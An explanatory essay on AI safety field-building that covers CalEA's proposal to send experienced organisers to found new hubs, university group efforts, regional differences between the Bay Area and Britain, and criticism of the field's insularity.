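In late August 2026, CalEA's *AI Safety Hub Free Agency* proposed a way to open hubs with fewer experienced founders. A "Free Agent", an organiser who had already built something similar, would spend three to six months in a city setting up a hub with a local partner. The partner would own the project from the start and receive a competitive local salary. After leaving, the Free Agent would check in every week or two and could start another hub elsewhere. The goal was to open three or four hubs a year.

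CalEA had founded an AI safety group in Lisbon as an outsider and found that people there were already interested but had no group to join. The proposal also mentions the Singapore AI Safety Hub, whose founder, Miro Plueckebaum, isn't from Singapore. That example is less helpful because Plueckebaum had already worked in the city for ByteDance. The candidate locations included Seoul, Kyiv and Jakarta, as well as EU countries that had no AI safety group, such as Estonia and Romania.

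A commenter was sceptical of sending an experienced organiser, because a hub depends on local knowledge and contacts, and thought existing advisers could give the same guidance remotely. *Start an AIS safety field-building organization* already offers organisers of any city or national group calls with an adviser and invites them to monthly meetings. But even with good advice, a busy local founder might never get round to finding a venue or setting up a legal entity.

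Visa rules would limit the plan in some places. According to CalEA, a foreigner can stay in Georgia for a year without a visa, but usually only 30 days in Rwanda and 15 in Egypt. Visitors may also lack permission to work.

No city appears to have received an organiser under the proposal by December 2026. The most similar projects are for universities. *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* (Chin and Rodskog, 2026) announced a project in July to find students who could start groups, with funding from Kairos. Only 37 of the top 100 American universities had such a group. The team was prepared to do some of the organising for promising groups itself or send volunteers from elsewhere. Vy Tran, another resident in *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*, was working out how Kairos might place experienced organisers full-time with student groups.

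Kairos, which backs these projects, has raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years. The projects could show whether an outsider can build a group that lasts after the outsider leaves. But a student group doesn't need a lease, so success at a university wouldn't prove that the method works for an office.

CalEA's measures of success don't require an office either. They include at least ten regulars at events, ten graduates of a fellowship, and five people from each city who get into further fellowships or jobs. A discussion group in a borrowed room could meet all of these targets. The project would still count as a success if those five people then moved to London, even though their city would have lost its most promising members.

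### Do the Bay Area and Britain think differently?

Supporters of more hubs sometimes claim that the British and Bay Area communities have distinct priorities and improve each other's work through debate. The evidence seems to be mainly impressions. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts about how advanced AI might develop, its risks and what the field should do. The interviewer found more opposition than expected to standard views, such as the belief that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. The interviews are good evidence that experts disagree, but 17 people are too few to usefully compare the two regions.

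Researchers in London have more contact with the British government, while those in Berkeley are closer to American companies, so they may choose different projects even if they hold the same beliefs. LISA also aimed to encourage many different research agendas when it opened. However, these differences may be limited because MATS trains people in both places, Coefficient funds hubs in both, and the head of FAR.AI in Berkeley is a trustee of LISA.

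A survey could settle part of the question. Suppose someone asked 50 researchers in each region whether takeover by misaligned AI is the main threat, and half of those in the Bay Area agreed. The share in Britain who agreed would have to be below about 30% or above about 70% for the difference to be unlikely to be due to chance. Even a clear difference might only mean that researchers had moved to places where others agreed with them.

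Roytburg and Miller found a divide between safety and ethics research, which is the best-measured divide in the field and is based on subject rather than location. A researcher at LISA may well have more in common with someone at Constellation than with an AI ethicist at a university across London.

### The argument about insularity

In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Celia Ford treated London and the Bay Area as parts of the same closed community. She argued that AI safety researchers had built their own system for training, funding and publishing because universities were slow and often dismissive. This let them move quickly, but they lost outside scrutiny. When funders and researchers live and work in the same few buildings, they can mistake an idea that is popular there for an established truth.

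Ford's main example was mechanistic interpretability. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had called the surge of interest in it misguided and attributed the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Some academic language researchers complained that newcomers kept rediscovering existing methods. Ford also cited researchers who compared work on AI scheming with studies of language in apes 50 years ago, when enthusiasts read too much into the animals' behaviour.

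Ford also reported that insularity has practical advantages. Alex Altair, who had recently been choosing people for a research team, told her it was much easier to take on someone he knew than to vet a stranger. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research said that even a fast conference takes about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI. Ford disclosed that Coefficient, the field's largest donor, is also the main funder of Transformer, which published this criticism of the field.

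Readers disagreed about how much of the criticism still applied. One told Transformer that most of it was "a few years out of date", because training programmes now look for people outside effective altruism, with BlueDot Impact, for instance, advertising on LinkedIn. Another pointed to the UK AI Security Institute's efforts to involve academics, including a £15 million grant programme that could fund only half the projects it wanted to. The same reader claimed that most MATS participants publish at a main conference. This may be an overestimate, since MATS-led papers in the conference count made up only a fraction of its total output.

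A third reader accepted that the field was insular but thought any fast-moving field had to be insular, and that academic committees would only slow it down. Someone who runs an AI safety programme agreed with Ford and said people in the field spend too little time checking their assumptions. In the comments on a later article in Transformer, a newcomer described feeling ostracised at safety organisations for not expecting doom. These comments are evidence that some people have had such experiences, but they don't establish how common the experiences are.

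More hubs would reduce insularity only if their members thought differently from those in existing hubs. A hub that starts with a handbook from London, money from Coefficient and mentors in Berkeley could easily become the same community in another city. The African Hub at the University of Cape Town is a more promising source of disagreement because it has its own definition of AI safety and different funders. A large hub could also become less insular, for example by offering more of its desks to sceptical academics.

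One of the main risks CalEA lists is that a new hub might drift from the values of the field's core. Ford would presumably welcome some of that drift. An organiser can't promise funders both that a distant hub will keep the core's views and that it will catch the core's mistakes.

### What the two sides disagree about

Much of the disagreement is about who would use a new hub. Supporters have in mind people like an engineer in Seattle who would otherwise stay in her old job, while critics have in mind people like a graduate in Toronto who would otherwise have gone to Berkeley. When Topaz and Covarrubias were considering an office near Harvard, they asked who would want to work there. Before opening a hub, organisers could also ask those people what they would do without it, to find out how many are in each group.

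The two sides also disagree about the best use of a founder's time. Supporters think an organiser who spends six months in Jakarta opens the field to a country of well over 200 million people. Critics would rather that person spent the six months managing researchers who already have a promising project but nobody to run it. This dispute would matter less if the new management courses and residencies produced many more capable organisers.

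People may disagree about new hubs mostly because they disagree about how soon extremely powerful AI will arrive. Someone who expects it in two years has far less reason to build up a research community in a new city than someone who expects it in 20. But newcomers may become useful sooner than people with short timelines assume. Kairos used to estimate that its most promising participants needed one to three years to have an impact, and now estimates five to nine months. It attributes the change mainly to a greater sense of urgency, which has led some people to drop out of university or leave well-paid jobs for AI safety. The estimate covers only the strongest participants, many of whom may have had a large hub nearby.
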